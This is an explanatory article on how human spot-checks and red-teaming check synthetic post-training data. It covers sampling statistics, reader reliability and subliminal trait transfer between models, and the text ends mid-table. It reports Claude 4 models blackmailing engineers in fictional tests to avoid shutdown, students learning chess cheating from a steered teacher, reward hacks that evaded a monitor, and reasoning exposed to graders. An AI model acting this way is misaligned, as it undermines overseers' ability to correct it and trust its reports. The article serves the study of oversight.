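# Human Red-Teaming and Spot-Checks in Synthetic Post-Training

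## Where human judgment remains in synthetic post-training

Human red-teaming and spot-checks are two ways for people to examine a language model when other models have written much of its training material. In a spot-check, a person reads a small sample of the training data or the model's outputs. In human red-teaming, people search for inputs that make the trained model behave badly. Both are part of post-training, which turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. Companies first did post-training with examples and ratings from people. Models now produce many of these, and the examples, rankings and documents they produce for training are called synthetic data.

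### How post-training works, with and without people

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, because web pages do both. Developers correct this with supervised examples, preference ranking and reinforcement learning, usually in combination.

Supervised training uses prompts paired with good answers, and adjusts the model's parameters to make each successive piece of the answer more probable given what came before it. Either people or a model can write the answers. Developers sometimes give the writing model extra instructions about how to behave and delete them before training, so that the trained model learns to behave that way without being told to.

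Preference ranking takes less writing. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such comparisons the developer trains a preference model, which gives every answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

and training sets the scores so that the formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible. Nothing in it depends on who made the choices. A judge model, meaning a model that scores, ranks or filters outputs in place of a human rater, can fill in the labels and the rest of the procedure stays the same. If the judge has a consistent bias, the preference model learns the bias.

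In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a preference model, from a judge model with a rubric, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Even in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a preference model trained on people's earlier comparisons normally scores the answers during the run, rather than people scoring each one.

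Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a method called Constitutional AI around these substitutions. TDWI (2026), a trade publisher on data and analytics, explains that a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written set of principles, and revises it. The revised answers become examples for supervised training. The model then produces pairs of answers, and a separate model picks the one that fits the principles better. People still write the principles, but they no longer have to write or compare the answers.

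### Character training in 2024

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes one example, the "character training" pipeline first used on Claude 3. The training aimed at traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness as well as the avoidance of harm. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person. In one, the model commits to telling people the truth instead of what it thinks they want to hear, and in another, it acknowledges that it is an artificial intelligence without a body.

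Claude did the next three steps. It generated messages a user might send that were relevant to a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself. It was then shown the traits and wrote several answers to each message. Finally, it ranked its own answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained a preference model on these rankings and used it to instil the character.

Claude was thus both the generator (the model, with its prompts, that writes the data) and the judge, so a misreading of a trait could affect both roles. For example, one trait describes a readiness to disagree with views that Claude considers unethical, extreme or mistaken. If Claude took this to mean contradicting users often, it would write quarrelsome answers and rank them highly, and no later step in the automated part would correct the misreading. A person has to check for such errors, and can do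 so at several points.

| Point in the pipeline | Who or what produces it | What a person can check there |
|---|---|---|
| Trait list | Researchers | Whether the wording captures the intention |
| User messages | Claude | Whether people would ask such things, and which subjects are missing |
| Answers | Claude | Whether they show the trait or a caricature of it |
| Rankings | Claude | Whether the reader would have chosen the same answer |
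| Preference model | Training on the rankings | Its scores for answers that people have already judged |
| Trained model | Training against the preference model | Its behaviour in conversation, including with hostile users |

Anthropic wrote that this method can teach traits "without the need for human interaction or feedback". It also called the construction and adjustment of traits relatively hands-on, with researchers closely checking how each trait changed the model's behaviour. These statements are compatible because people wrote the traits and judged the resulting model but supplied no labels. Anthropic did not say whether anyone regularly read the messages, answers and rankings in between.

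Nathan Lambert advised a student project that built an open version of character training. People wrote a constitution for each personality by hand, and an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, answered prompts with that constitution in view. The project used those answers as the preferred ones and the trained model's own answers, produced without the constitution, as the rejected ones, so the recipe needs no rater. A further round trained the model on its own reflections about its character. In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025) reports that imprinting a character was easy but getting the data to match the intention was hard, because data meant to enforce a personality easily goes wrong in unexpected ways. A judge model can compare an answer with the written constitution, but it takes one of the constitution's writers, or someone who knows their purpose, to notice when the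 text fails to express what they wanted.

### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic says its approach has changed significantly since the 2024 pipeline. On 21 January 2026, it released a new constitution (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026), which replaced a list of standalone principles with a long explanation of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to construct many kinds of synthetic data: material that helps it learn the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers in line with its values, and rankings of possible answers. The last three correspond closely to the 2024 steps, but the earlier description includes no counterpart to the material for learning the constitution.

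Anthropic also treats the constitution as the final authority, and all other training should be consistent with it. More of the data therefore depends on one text, so a badly judged passage could affect more of the data than a badly worded trait could in 2024. However, *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it.

A more detailed disclosure followed in May. Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic's researchers wanted training data that would stop this and similar behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a dataset of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. They made it in six steps:

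1. Split the constitution into sections that separate prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult, moderately high-stakes problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the draft, with guidance on how to improve it.
5. Generate an answer under a temporary instruction that encourages responses in line with the constitution.
6. Have Claude read the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

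The most valuable step in the pipeline was the final rewrite, an editing job that Claude does. When the researchers left it out, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test cases, compared with about 1% for the full pipeline. Leaving out the review of the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error. Humans wrote the guidance and the temporary instructions, and they chose Claude Sonnet 4 to do the writing because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove.

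Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents that look like ordinary pretraining text, including 14 million tokens (word fragments) of fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. A person would need hundreds of hours to read this one experimental dataset at an average speed.

### Why spot-checks and red-teaming cannot replace each other

A spot-check of training data usually uses a random sample to estimate how much of the dataset a careful reviewer would reject. Because the sample is random, the estimate can be extended to the items nobody read. A red-teamer instead picks inputs that seem likely to make the model fail. If 30 of 100 attacks succeed, the developer learns how the model can fail, but not how often it will fail for ordinary users. Finding no problems in a sample of the training data is also only weak evidence about how the trained model will respond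 to such attacks.

Anthropic's experiments show that a dataset can look good to a reviewer and still improve a model's behavior only modestly. Before they arrived at the advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues trained on about 10,000 synthetic transcripts in which the assistant had an unethical way to reach its goal and did not take it. A judge model had filtered out the exceptions. Anyone who sampled this dataset and checked only whether the assistant had behaved properly would have approved nearly all of it. Yet training on it lowered the rate of misconduct in very similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers changed the instructions so that the answers more often included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. An attentive reader might have noticed that the original answers contained little of this reasoning, but the researchers had to test the trained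 model to learn that it mattered.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the text of the data. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), describes such a case from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one of the company's periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose. A dataset contained examples of bad behaviour followed by the model's own admission of it, and the model was supposed to learn the admission. A bug gave every assistant turn full weight in training, so the model learned the bad behaviour too. Someone reading only the transcripts could have missed the problem, because the text could have been exactly as intended. The early model became about twice as likely as a comparable predecessor to continue from harmful text placed at the start of its own answer. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before the affected training.

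Testing the model does not reveal the cause of a failure. After the blackmail results, Anthropic's researchers had three explanations: their alignment training accidentally rewarded the behaviour, some other part of the training generalised badly, or the safety training had gaps and the model fell back on patterns from pretraining. The transcripts of the failure did not show which was correct. The researchers had to examine what the training data covered and retrain models on altered versions of it before concluding that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible.

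### How much human input is left

In the character pipeline, models have replaced most human judgment, and what remains is largely limited to spot-checks and red-teaming. Anthropic's post-training as a whole also uses human judgment in other ways, and the best evidence of this comes from a safety lapse.

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives about 50,000 people and around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of some 2,700 per person, and thezvi takes the same totals from the report. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed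 set of answers.

An exchange didn't necessarily produce a human judgment, though. The total includes red-teaming exercises and some use by Anthropic's own teams, and neither account gives the share that became training data. Some contractors may also have used AI to do the work. But even if only one exchange in a hundred produced a considered human preference, Anthropic would still have collected 1.3 million such preferences in eleven months.

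About 1,000 software engineers compare code from two models for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to IT之家's *Anthropic被曝雇1000名人类工程师训练Claude Code* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's. They work through the data-labelling company Snorkel AI, write the prompts themselves, and choose the output they prefer without knowing which version of the model they are rating. Two contractors said the pay is $280 for a task of about an hour. Anthropic presumably pays this much because it believes the engineers' preferences add something it cannot get from a judge model.

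Anthropic's descriptions of its data also suggest a mixture. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's documentation for Claude 4, which lists data from labelling services and paid contractors, from users who opted in, and from inside the company. Kutasov and colleagues add that the great majority of the Claude 4 data for training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless was standard chat-based RLHF data. They do not say how many of the comparisons people made, but the term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" implies that people made many of them.

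Human input is plentiful in preference comparisons for chat and code but scarcest in the synthetic material used to teach character and values: the constitution documents, the stories, the advice conversations and Claude's rankings of its own answers. After people write the principles and prompts for that material, almost all direct human judgment of it comes from spot-checks and tests of the trained model.

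Reinforcement learning falls somewhere in between, because people's earlier preferences can shape the scores, but the scoring and some of the checking are automatic. According to thezvi, a Claude model screens all of Anthropic's training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model being trained earns its rewards) for incentives to seek power.

Plentiful human judgment in one stage of post-training makes up only a little for its scarcity in another. An engineer who compares two pieces of code never sees the stories that shaped the model's character. A contractor in an open-ended conversation may run into a flaw that those stories caused and mark the answer down. The low rating discourages the flaw, but the stories stay in the training set until somebody reads them.

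## How people sample and read synthetic training data

A spot-check mainly estimates a dataset's defect rate, the share of items that a careful reviewer would reject. Three research teams have published 100-item audits of their own synthetic datasets.

### The steps of a spot-check

*Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its audit procedure in the most detail. Models wrote most of the paper's benchmark, a set of test questions for AI systems that search for information. Each item contains a question, an answer, supporting documents, irrelevant documents, and documents that a model wrote to mislead. Although these are test items, a developer could audit training data in the same way.

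Yao and colleagues sampled 100 items that had passed their automated filters. They set quotas to match the dataset's mix of six question types, with at least five items of each, and also took account of language, subject and complexity. Without quotas, about one in eight random samples of 100 would miss a type that makes up 2% of a dataset.

The sample came only from accepted items, so readers could find bad items that the filters had let through but not good items that the filters had discarded. Wrongly discarded items matter when the data is used to teach behaviour. If a filter deleted every answer in which the assistant disagreed with a user, each remaining answer could look fine, and a reader would have to notice that disagreement was missing.

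Before the audit, three graduate students independently judged 20 practice items, discussed their disagreements with a fourth researcher, and wrote down the rules they agreed on. The rules covered four yes-or-no questions: whether the supporting documents are enough to answer the question, whether its wording gives the answer away, whether the irrelevant documents really are irrelevant, and whether a reader can tell from the item itself why each misleading document is wrong. An item counted as usable only if it passed all four.

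The students then judged the 100 items separately. The researchers hid the generator's notes on why each misleading document was wrong, since a reader who sees an explanation may only check whether it sounds right.

When the three readers disagreed, the majority decided, which left 94 of the 100 items usable. The agreement figures that Yao and colleagues report imply that all three readers accepted 84 items, all three rejected 4, and they split on the other 12. The defect rate is therefore 6% by majority vote, but it would be 4% if rejection had to be unanimous and 16% if one objection were enough. When the items teach values, there is a good case for acting on a single objection, because the dissenter may have noticed something the others missed. The readers can then discuss the split items instead of settling them by vote.

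Once the team knows the rate of bad items, it can delete them, repair them, or change the generator's instructions and produce the data again. Yao and colleagues deleted the few items that their readers had rejected. Repair takes more work, and people can do it by hand for a few dozen items but not for hundreds of thousands. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing judge models in which reviewers accept, edit or reject synthetic test items one at a time. For one test, a model altered 16 transcripts (full records of an AI agent's work) to violate a grading rubric. Reviewers had to edit 14 of them, mainly because the model's safety guardrails had interfered. For another test, the model altered 16 transcripts to satisfy the rubric, and reviewers edited only 2.

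Deleting the items that readers reject does almost nothing for the rest of the dataset. Take 4,000 items with a defect rate of 14%. Someone who reads 100 of them will find and delete about 14 bad ones. The other 3,900 still contain about 546 bad ones, because nobody has touched them, and the defect rate of the whole dataset falls only from 14% to 13.7%. In general, if N items have a defect rate p and readers remove the bad ones from a random sample of n, the remaining rate is about

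p(N − n) / (N − pn),

which hardly differs from p unless n is a large part of N. Yao and colleagues computed their rates before removing anything, and they warn that the figures do not describe the dataset they released. Measuring that would take a new sample. To improve the unread items, a team has to work out what the bad ones have in common, then search the dataset for it or correct the step that produced it.

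### What three published audits measured

In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited training data. In their pipeline, a model collects real office files from the web and writes a task based on them, with a list of grading criteria. A small model then trains on these tasks to do office work.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, built test data by having a model write pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer meets every criterion on a list and the other is written to break some of them. A pretrained model's ability to tell the two apart helps predict how well it will perform after post-training.

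| Audit | Dataset | Items read | What the readers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Benchmark of 429 questions | 100 | Four properties of each item | 94% usable |
| Pan and colleagues | About 4,000 training tasks | 100 | Match with the intended workflow | 86% |
| | | | Validity of the grading criteria | 99.8% |
| | | | Visual presentation of the finished work | 97% |
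| Li and colleagues | 28,683 test pairs | 100 | Whether the pipeline had labelled the pair correctly | 92% agreement |

The 99.8% is a share of grading criteria, while the 86% is a share of tasks. Tasks average about 15 criteria, so the 100 tasks contained roughly 1,500, of which two were wrong. The 14 tasks outside the 86% stayed on topic but departed from the workflow, for instance by asking for descriptive calculations where it called for a causal analysis.

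Pan and colleagues also checked the same 100 tasks for two other properties. The attached files were consistent with one another in 95 tasks, and 85 tasks could be completed from their instructions and files. One inconsistent task combined specifications for graphics processors with data on Bitcoin-mining machines that use a different type of chip. Depending on how the failures overlap, between 61 and 85 of the 100 tasks passed all five checks, a much lower share than 99.8%.

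Li and colleagues' reviewers had to confirm that the good answer met every criterion and that the bad answer broke exactly the intended ones. Items in this dataset average more than 11,000 tokens, so a sample of 100 contains over a million tokens and would take roughly 60 hours to read at a normal pace.

Most of these questions are about correctness, such as whether the answer follows from the documents, whether the arithmetic is right, or whether the label fits. Li and colleagues come closest to asking about values, since some of their criteria concern safety, like refusing harmful requests. But their reviewers judged only whether an answer met a criterion, not whether the criterion was good.

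That is a sensible way to audit office tasks, but it isn't enough for data meant to teach character, as Kutasov and colleagues' first 10,000 transcripts showed. A rubric for such data would need to cover questions like whether an answer gives the reasons the people who wrote the principles would give, or whether a thousand answers in the same tone would make the model preachy. Two readers can disagree on either question without making a mistake.

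### How reliable the readers are

Readers disagree even about factual questions. Any two of Yao and colleagues' three readers agreed on whether an item was usable 92% of the time on average. But the readers accepted about 91% of items, and two people who each accepted 91% of items at random would agree about 84% of the time. The usual correction for chance is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

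which here gives (0.92 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84), or about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yao and colleagues caution that their own figure lacks this correction. With it, the readers agreed only moderately about which items were bad, despite the practice round and the written rules.

Readers' standards can also change as they read. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) recounts that Shankar and colleagues described this in 2024 as "criteria drift", in which people who grade model outputs discover and revise their criteria as they go. Someone may not realise that flattery bothers them until the tenth flattering answer, after they have approved the first nine. A practice round lets readers make some of these discoveries earlier. Fixing the criteria after the practice round keeps the standard constant, but a reader who then finds an unforeseen fault at item 60 has nowhere to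 record it. It is better to let readers add a criterion and recheck the earlier items.

*Who's Keeping Score?* presents Attune, a later tool that helps people derive scoring rules from the outputs. Users compare outputs that received the same score with outputs that received different ones. But the rules have to account for every item, so they become more complicated as the data becomes more varied.

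Standards also drift over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, and the average rise across the models was 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the change on other unchanged pairs in the same months reduced the average rise to 0.19 points.

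A team that spot-checks every new batch has the same problem, because a rising defect rate could mean worse data or stricter readers. The team can separate the two by mixing some items from old batches into each new one. The voters compared answers without anything like Yao and colleagues' codebook, so trained reviewers may well drift less.

Readers with a stable standard still overlook things, and they may overlook more when there is little to find. The evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target in an image. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss targets much more often when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

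*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn". In Wolfe and colleagues' later experiments, searching in pairs or being forced to respond more slowly did not make rare targets easier to find. Short runs with many targets and with feedback did help, but they also produced more false alarms.

Researchers have proposed different reasons why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. People may also start to require more evidence before reporting a target they seldom see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools studies of such shifts and feedback's role in them.

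Experiments on images such as X-rays cannot supply a miss rate for transcripts, because the tasks are too different. A transcript reader spends minutes on each item and answers explicit questions about it, which should reduce misses, but the fault may be a tone or an omission, with no particular spot on the page to find. A team can measure its own miss rate by planting known defects among the items. If readers catch 60% of the planted defects and reject 6% of the ordinary items, the true defect rate is about 10% (0.06 / 0.6), assuming that planted defects are as hard to spot as natural ones and that readers rarely reject good items.

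### Contractors who use AI to do the reading

A research team can read 100 items itself, but companies that need far more human judgment hire contractors, some of whom use a model to do the work. Cox (2026) reported this in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media on 22 September and based on internal documents and interviews. The projects it describes can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Some of them read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, including for flattery and for language that makes the chatbot sound human.

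Firms that supply these workers have dismissed several people for using AI. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", though Cox gives no overall rate. Another, who lost the job after using AI, described needing "a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said its contracts strictly prohibit using AI and it immediately removes anyone it catches.

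Catching contractors who use AI depends on other contractors. The checkers' instructions forbid them to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, and rule out AI-detection software as unreliable. They look for repeated words, characteristic punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell suspects which signs they noticed. These signs mostly appear in written comments, so a contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, waits a few minutes and clicks on that answer leaves much less evidence.

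When contractors consult a chatbot, the company pays for and records a human judgment but gets a judge model's opinion. Its usual quality measures may not reveal this. Three contractors who consult the same chatbot will probably agree more often than three people working alone, so the agreement rate could rise while the check gets worse. The damage is greatest when the question is about values. A second reader can catch a wrong factual judgment by checking the documents, but with flattery the company wanted to measure the person's own reaction, which the documents can't supply.

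People can also spoil ratings without using AI. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Having many raters gives some protection. Suppose 90% of honest raters prefer answer A. If a tenth of all ratings are random, the recorded preference for A falls to 86%, and if a tenth come from people who reverse their real choice, it falls to 82%, so A still wins. A spot-check by one reader lacks this protection. A careless reader who approves everything produces the same record as a careful reader of a flawless dataset, unless defects have been planted for them to find.

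### What no reader can see

Even a careful reader can't detect some properties of training data. Cloud and colleagues reported the clearest case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. A model trained on another model's output acquires a trait from it, even though the output has no visible connection to the trait.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment. Researchers give one model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the owl instruction. When later asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl. Cloud and colleagues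 also found the effect when the teacher produced code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the teacher was misaligned.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per trait. They compared each student with a control student, which had trained on lists from a teacher without the special instruction. In one case the trait was a preference for Donald Trump. The student named Trump in about 78% of its answers and the control student in about 0.06%.

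The researchers also tested whether a simple statistical classifier could tell lists from a teacher model with a preference for pandas apart from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A person reading the lists would hardly do better.

The teacher's instruction makes some continuations slightly more probable, and training on thousands of lists adds up these differences, even though no single number means "owl". According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns an internal direction that has roughly the same effect as the instruction. This would also explain why the effect largely depends on teacher and student sharing a base model, since different base models represent things differently.

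Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tests three animals between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, and finds no transfer in either direction. But Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different models when they trained two students on a million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A student built on Meta's Llama named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

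The effect also varies when the teacher and student share a base model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral, and some students became less likely to name their teacher's preferred animal. The training method matters too. Feng and colleagues trained a student on the same 25,800 lists in two ways. It named the cat 3% of the time when training adjusted all of its parameters, and 87% of the time when training adjusted only a very small add-on. With enough data, full training also transferred the preference, although one animal required a million lists.

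Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, studied cheating rather than favourite animals. They steered a teacher towards cheating in a computer chess game and trained students on 100,000 of its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before this training. They learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to many possible next tokens as well as the numbers it wrote, so a person reading the lists would have seen only part of what the students learned from.

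A reader can find more in data written in ordinary language. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday requests, and filters remove any answer that refers to the subject of that preference. Feng and colleagues note that people and judge models can often spot traces of the preference in the remaining answers. In one dataset, from a teacher that preferred Catholicism, about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A random sample of 100 answers would more likely than not contain no such words, and few readers would object to one if they saw it.

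A preference can even enter through the choice of examples, with no new text at all. Aden-Ali and colleagues devised a method that starts from an existing set of preference pairs. For a prompt p with preferred answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, it measures how far a hidden instruction s would push a model π towards the preferred answer:

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)].

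The method keeps the pairs with the highest w, and a student trained on them can acquire the preference that s describes. Feng and colleagues applied it to 1.55 million pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, after removing those that mentioned owls, and kept about 37,000. Each pair they kept is genuine and the bias is in the selection, so someone who checked the pairs one by one would find nothing wrong.

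Scores can also transmit traits. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), a student model wrote its own answers while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability of each token. The student still became misaligned, more so than when it trained on the teacher's text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's hidden preference can reach a student that trains only on its own outputs and the judge's scores. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different base models.

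Some defences do not rely on reading the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it tests, and presents an automated method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming task performance. However, an Anthropic stress test in October 2026 showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

Anthropic's character training resembles the owl experiment in that one Claude model learns from answers that another wrote under an instruction the student never sees. In character training, transferring a trait is the purpose, and the intended trait is visible in the text. But if the two models share a base, the generator's unintended traits could also pass to the student, and a spot-check would not reveal them. This is another reason to choose a well-behaved model as the generator, as Kutasov and colleagues did.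 Askin and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that the safety of training on another model's output depends on how well aligned that model is, as well as on what the data contains.

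## What a sample of a given size can show

Even an obvious defect goes unnoticed if the sample doesn't contain it. Suppose that a share p of the items in a large dataset is defective and someone reads n items chosen at random. Each item is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one defect is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Items read | p = 8% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
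|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.98% | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 95% |

A sample of 100 items will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one item in twelve but almost certainly miss one that affects one in ten thousand. When the fault rate p is small, the chance of finding the fault depends on the expected number of faulty items in the sample, which is p times the sample size n. When that number is 3, the chance of finding at least one is 95%.

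If n randomly chosen items contain no defects, the 95% upper bound on the dataset's defect rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, a sample this size would be clean less than 5% of the time. The rule comes from the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)^n, where p is the defect rate. Setting this to 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. After a clean sample of 100, the defect rate could still be about 3%, or about 860 bad items in a dataset the size of Li and colleagues' 28,683 test pairs.

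### Why a growing dataset needs no larger sample

The size of the dataset does not appear in these formulas. It does appear in the full expression for the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's defect rate and the true one, but it makes little difference there. For a dataset of N items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

With a true rate of 8% and 100 items read, the standard error is 2.68 percentage points for a dataset of 4,000 items and 2.71 points for one of ten million. The second factor matters only when the sample is a large part of the dataset. For a benchmark of 429 questions, like the one Yao and colleagues audited, the error falls to 2.38 points.

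A team whose dataset grows from 4,000 to ten million items can keep reading 100 items and estimate the overall defect rate about as precisely as before. A rule of reading 1% would require 40 items from the small dataset, which is too few, and 100,000 from the large one, which is far more than needed to estimate a rate.

The number of items in doubt does grow, however. Li and colleagues' reviewers agreed with the pipeline's label on 92 of 100 pairs. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂:

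|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving this for p̂ = 0.92 and n = 100 gives a 95% interval from about 85% to 96%. Reviewers might therefore dispute roughly 1,200 to 4,300 labels across all 28,683 pairs. In a dataset of ten million pairs, the same audit result would imply about 410,000 to 1.5 million disputed labels. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as much reading. If reviewers had agreed with 368 labels out of 400 (also 92%), the range for the 28,683 pairs would still be about 1,600 to 3,200.

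Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a repair worked. Suppose a team finds 14 defects in 100 items, changes the generator's instructions, and finds 6 in 100 new items. Even if the true defect rate were 10% both times, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 8% of the time.

The fraction of the dataset read matters for only one question, whether the dataset contains a particular item, such as a single planted passage. A random sample of n items from N has an n/N chance of including it, or about 0.3% for 100 items out of 28,683. Only a search or a nearly complete reading can rule it out.

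### Readers who miss defects, and the hours they need

So far the reader has caught every defect in the sample. If a reader catches only a share s, the chance of noticing at least one becomes

1 − (1 − sp)^n,

and the upper bound after a clean sample rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). A reader who catches 60% of defects and finds none in 100 items can rule out defect rates above 5%, where a perfect reader could rule out rates above 3%. To have a 95% chance of noticing a fault in one item out of a thousand, the imperfect reader needs about 5,000 items instead of 3,000.

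A second reader can make up for some of the misses, either by reading the same items or by reading new ones. If two people each catch 60% of defects, and miss them independently, together they will catch 84% of the defects in 100 shared items. If they split 200 items between them, they will catch 60% of twice as many defects, which is 43% more on average. Splitting the work is therefore better for discovering that a fault exists. Shared items are still necessary when people disagree about what counts as a defect, as Yao and colleagues' three readers did.

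A single value of s also hides differences between kinds of defect. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured something similar for an automated monitor that looks for reward hacks, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. For about 90% of the hacks tested, the monitor raised flags often enough for Anthropic to treat the hack as a severe issue. The rest had features in common. In some, the model did only the part of the task that would be graded, and in one it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Human readers also miss some kinds of fault more than others, and even a very large sample helps little with a fault they rarely recognise.

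Reading time usually limits n. Li and colleagues' long pairs take about 36 minutes each to read, so 1,000 of them take 600 hours and 30,000 take 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person. A reader who catches 60% of defects would need 30,000 hours to have the same chance of noticing a fault in one item out of ten thousand as a reader who catches them all has in 18,000. At the same pace, 1,000 short chat exchanges of around 500 tokens take about 26 hours and 30,000 take 780.

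### The exposure of Claude's reasoning

Anthropic's training provides a case for testing these numbers. Many models write out private reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of planned misbehavior. Anthropic tries to keep this text from the grader, which computes the reward. If the grader has access to the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and to leave out anything that would reveal misbehavior.

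In the April risk update, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had already reported a smaller error, in which the reasoning affected the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of episodes.

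Alex Mallen argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) that a spot-check of 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would contain eight affected episodes on average and would have a 99.98% chance of containing at least one. The chance of the sample containing an episode affected by the smaller error is at most 1%, and Mallen accepts that an audit would have had more trouble finding that error.

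According to Mallen, the auditor has to read the exact input that the reward function or reward model received, and has to be told that the reasoning must stay out of it. An ordinary transcript is supposed to include the reasoning, so nothing there would look wrong. Mallen suspects that miscommunication about this rule was part of the problem. An auditor who doesn't know the rule has an s of roughly zero, which reduces the 99.98% to roughly zero too. Finally, there may be no representative sample of the training environments before a first production run, so the audit might catch the error only in time for the next model.

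Anthropic has since revised its estimates. The table below lists the shares that thezvi quotes from the August 2026 Risk Report and what they imply for an audit.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
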